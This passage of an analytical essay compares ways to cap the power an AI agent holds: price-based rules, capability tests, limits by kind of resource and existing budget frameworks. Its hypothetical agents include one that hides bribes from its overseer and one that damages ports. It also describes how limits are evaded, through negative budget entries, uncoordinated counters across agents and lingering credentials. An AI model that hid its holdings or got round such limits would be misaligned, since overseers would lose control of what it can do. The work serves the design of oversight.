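A cap on planned-use value would stop the bribe taker, which a cap on exchange value would miss. But an overseer who knew about the bribes could refuse the agent without a valuation, and if the agent hid them, it would look exactly like the stock checker and pass. Audits and penalties may discourage such lies, but they don't affect the stock checker, which passes while telling the truth. Under the same cap, the forecaster would also be refused because it is good at its business, even though that business is harmless.

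Since the two dollar measures miss different things, an overseer might charge each asset at whichever is higher. If *Sᵢ* is the net sale price of asset *i*, *Uᵢ* is its planned-use value and *L* is the limit, the rule is:

max(*S*₁, *U*₁) + max(*S*₂, *U*₂) + … + max(*S*ₙ, *U*ₙ) ≤ *L*

Accountants already take the higher of an asset's value to its holder and its exchange value as its recoverable amount. The IASB records its predecessor's view that neither the market's expectations nor a reasonable estimate by the owner should take priority, because either could be wrong. Using the higher figure spares a company from writing down its assets, but under a cap it would count more against the agent's limit.

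The FTC, a US competition agency, uses a similar test to decide whether a deal is large enough that companies must report it in advance. It values publicly traded shares at the market price or the price paid, whichever is greater. It values assets that a buyer already holds from an earlier deal at the greater of the price paid and the fair market value at the time. An overseer could do the same, because an agent that pays $5,000 for a dataset with a market value of $2,000 has given some evidence that the data is worth at least $5,000 to it, without declaring any plan.

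Counting each asset at the higher of its two values helps a little with the five agents. The bribe taker now fails, and the port blocker's dataset counts as $2,000 instead of −$19,000, so a plan that loses money can't make room under the cap for other assets. But the port blocker still passes at $12,000 and the stock checker at $12,400, because the asset that matters in each case is low on both measures. The forecaster and the saver still fail.

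The rule can also refuse an agent that would pass under either measure alone:

| Asset | Net sale price | Planned-use value | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $30,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Dataset | $2,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| **Total** | **$32,000** | **$30,000** | **$55,000** |

If the agent can use the dataset without the server, $55,000 is a fair figure, because it could sell the server and keep the data. If the dataset is useless without the server, the agent can either keep both, which are worth $30,000 together, or sell both for $32,000. Both amounts are below $50,000, so refusing the agent under a $50,000 cap would be needless.

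The rule also takes more work to apply. The IASB lets a company stop after one estimate if it is higher than the figure in the company's books. Under a cap, one estimate above the limit is enough to refuse an agent, but an appraiser would need both estimates before allowing it.

### Capping what the agent could do

Enabled capability is the measure closest to what worries the overseer, and it distinguishes the stock checker from the forecaster. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes a maximum "agency level", which might not distinguish them because they could be the same AI system with different logins.

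Testing makes this rule expensive. To be 95% confident that an agent's chance of achieving one goal is below 0.25, an appraiser needs to see it fail 11 times in a row. A list of 20 goals would therefore require 220 attempts. If each attempt cost $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in, clearing one agent would cost about $37,000, plus the cost of realistic test systems. Copies of one model with similar tools could share results, but a new model would need new tests.

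The port blocker is a harder problem, since it passes only because nobody put ports on the list of goals. Exchange value also depends on a choice of goals, because a market price reflects what buyers want, weighted by how much money they have. A critic who finds a list of goals too arbitrary to enforce could therefore make the same objection to exchange value. An overseer with an explicit list can at least add ports to it.

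### Restricting access, data and influence by kind

If a cap bans administrator logins, nobody has to price one, and an overseer can check the ban against a list of the agent's permissions. Other writers also prefer to keep different limits separate. For example, *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes that the autonomy of coding agents depend on separate budgets for cost, reliability and human attention.

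However, categories ignore differences between the resources they group together. The forecaster fails because its login is an administrator's, even though the login is harmless. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a resource's value depends on the alternatives and on the cost of obtaining and using it, and a category doesn't reflect either.

A list of restricted kinds may also be incomplete. *Risks and Controls* warns that agents may accumulate unexpected resources, such as reputation, and that the systems they work in may have no controls on these. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe several gaps in spending limits. An agent can gain new powers from a free account, or keep a working credential after a purchase is refunded. Two permissions may also be acceptable separately but not together, such as reading sensitive data and publishing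 externally.

An overseer can close some of these gaps by listing what an agent may hold and refusing everything else. If the list omits something the agent should be allowed to hold, the agent's owner will probably complain, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden items would go unnoticed. Zhu and Wang propose a system that quarantines whatever an agent acquires until a separate check establishes what the acquisition would let the agent do. In their tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, though they constructed the sequences themselves. The system can't quarantine a reputation, because a reputation exists in other people's minds.

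Setting separate limits also means having no single total. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* argues that agents will need budgets in money, time, computing and risk, along with a language for combining and prioritising them. Any such language would need somebody to choose weights for the budgets, or at least rank them by importance.

### What the Agent Contracts framework limits

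Engineers already limit AI agents, mostly to control costs. The Agent Contracts framework and the spending tools that came out around the same time show which quantities are practical to count while an agent is working, though they are not proposals to limit an agent's power.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, begin with a team that received a $47,000 bill after two of its agents spent eleven days stuck in a loop of clarifications. Their framework sets a separate limit for each resource. One set of example limits includes 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 of outside spending. If *cᵢ* is how much of resource *i* the agent has used and *bᵢ* is the limit, then:

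*cᵢ* ≤ *bᵢ* for every *i*

A contract also restricts the kinds of action an agent may take by listing the skills it may use. An agent with a contract for data analysis can't make payments, even if it has technical access to a payment service.

A monitor outside the agent checks its resource use after each action and stops it when it breaches a limit. The monitor can summarise the agent's position without any prices by taking the fraction used of each resource, *cᵢ*/*bᵢ*, and the fraction of time that has passed, and reporting the largest. This number is a poor measure of total power, because an agent that has used 90% of its searches and 10% of everything else scores 0.9, the same as an agent that has used 90% of everything.

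Ye and Tan ran four experiments:

| Task | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code | 70 problems | 90% fewer tokens with a contract, and 52.9% success instead of 60.0% |
| Research by three agents | 50 topics | Shares of the budget never added up to more than the whole |
| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles | 70% success under the tightest contract and 86% under the loosest |
| Crisis messages | 24 scenarios | 23% fewer tokens with a contract, and similar quality |

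The token limit probably explains little of the 90% saving, because agents with a contract used about 3,500 tokens on average, far below their limit of 50,000. They also had at most three rounds of work instead of six, and they received updates on how much they had used. They solved 37 problems instead of 42, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the research experiment, the monitor stopped an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens only after it had used 56,000. Ye and Tan explain that a monitor can't count the tokens a model call uses until the call ends. A 40% overshoot may be tolerable for a bill, but with a cap on power, even one action over the limit can be too much if it cancels a hospital's deliveries.

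The puzzles are more relevant to power because a limit reduced what agents could do in them. The tightest contract allowed 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, while the loosest allowed 90 seconds and a moderate amount of it. But 26% of attempts timed out under the tightest contract, compared with 10% under the loosest. If those attempts count as failures, the timeouts account for the whole difference in success. The experiment is therefore better evidence about limiting time than about limiting reasoning.

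### What spending limits leave out

Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for a tool that runs agents, describes optional limits on dollars, tokens and working time. If the tool doesn't know a model's price, that model adds nothing to the dollar total because "there is no honest number to add". An agent that used only such models could work indefinitely under a 50-cent limit if the user set no other limit. Docker warns the user and marks the total as incomplete, and the user can enter a price. A token limit still works without one.

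A cap on power could include the same warning. If an appraiser records a login as "unpriced" instead of $0, the overseer knows that the total is incomplete.

*Concordat* (2026) describes another framework that counts tokens, tool calls and dollars. The part of the framework that runs the agents doesn't have model prices, so the application has to supply the dollar amounts. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its allowance by sharing its budget with another agent. The developers fixed this in the next version.

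Dividing work among agents can also defeat a limit. Microsoft built TokenOps to control the total cost of a job, even when several agents work on it. In an early test, two agents each kept their own count, so a $2 limit let them spend $4 between them. A shared record of spending fixed the problem. In 27 later trials, the average cost fell from 6.8 cents without controls to 1.4 cents with them, and the share of jobs that finished within the limit rose from 67% to 96%. But a cost cap doesn't show whether the money bought a correct answer, as Microsoft notes, or whether it bought a dangerous ability.

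Capping one quantity is often a poor way to limit another. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, though it doesn't show how common such failures are because Khan searched for them. Some operators had capped an agent's steps to limit its costs. When Khan tested this, spending reached about 14 times the dollar limit in the worst case, because some steps cost far more than others. In a separate test, Agent Contracts and a simple dollar counter both stayed within the limit. But capping dollars is probably an even worse way to limit power than capping steps is to limit spending, since every step at least has a price.

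These tools also measure what an agent uses, whereas a cap limits what it holds at any one time. An agent that earns and spends $40,000 every week never exceeds a $50,000 cap, though it spends about $2 million a year. An overseer would probably want to limit both use and holdings.

### Combining prices with tests

The most workable rule is probably to set limits by kind of asset and use tests to decide what to restrict. Money and ordinary compute would count at market price, which is easy to check and roughly reflects what they can buy, though the overseer would have to lower the limit as compute became more productive. Access, data and influence would count as unpriced, and an agent couldn't hold an unpriced asset until someone had tested what it enabled or placed it in a class that earlier tests had cleared.

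Under this rule, the stock checker and the bribe taker would lose the medicine login, while the forecaster could keep its stationery login after a test. The saver would still fail unless the overseer raised its limit, and the port blocker would still pass if nobody tested the dataset for harm to ports. The overseer would also have to test an agent occasionally with everything it holds, to catch small permissions that are dangerous in combination.

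The combination is untested, and it would be slow. An overseer who could run only a few tests should start with permissions that could do irreversible harm. An overseer who could run none would do better to ban administrator logins than to record them at $0. The ban would needlessly take away the forecaster's access to a stationery catalogue, but that is less harmful than letting the stock checker keep control of a hospital's medicine, which a value of $0 would allow.
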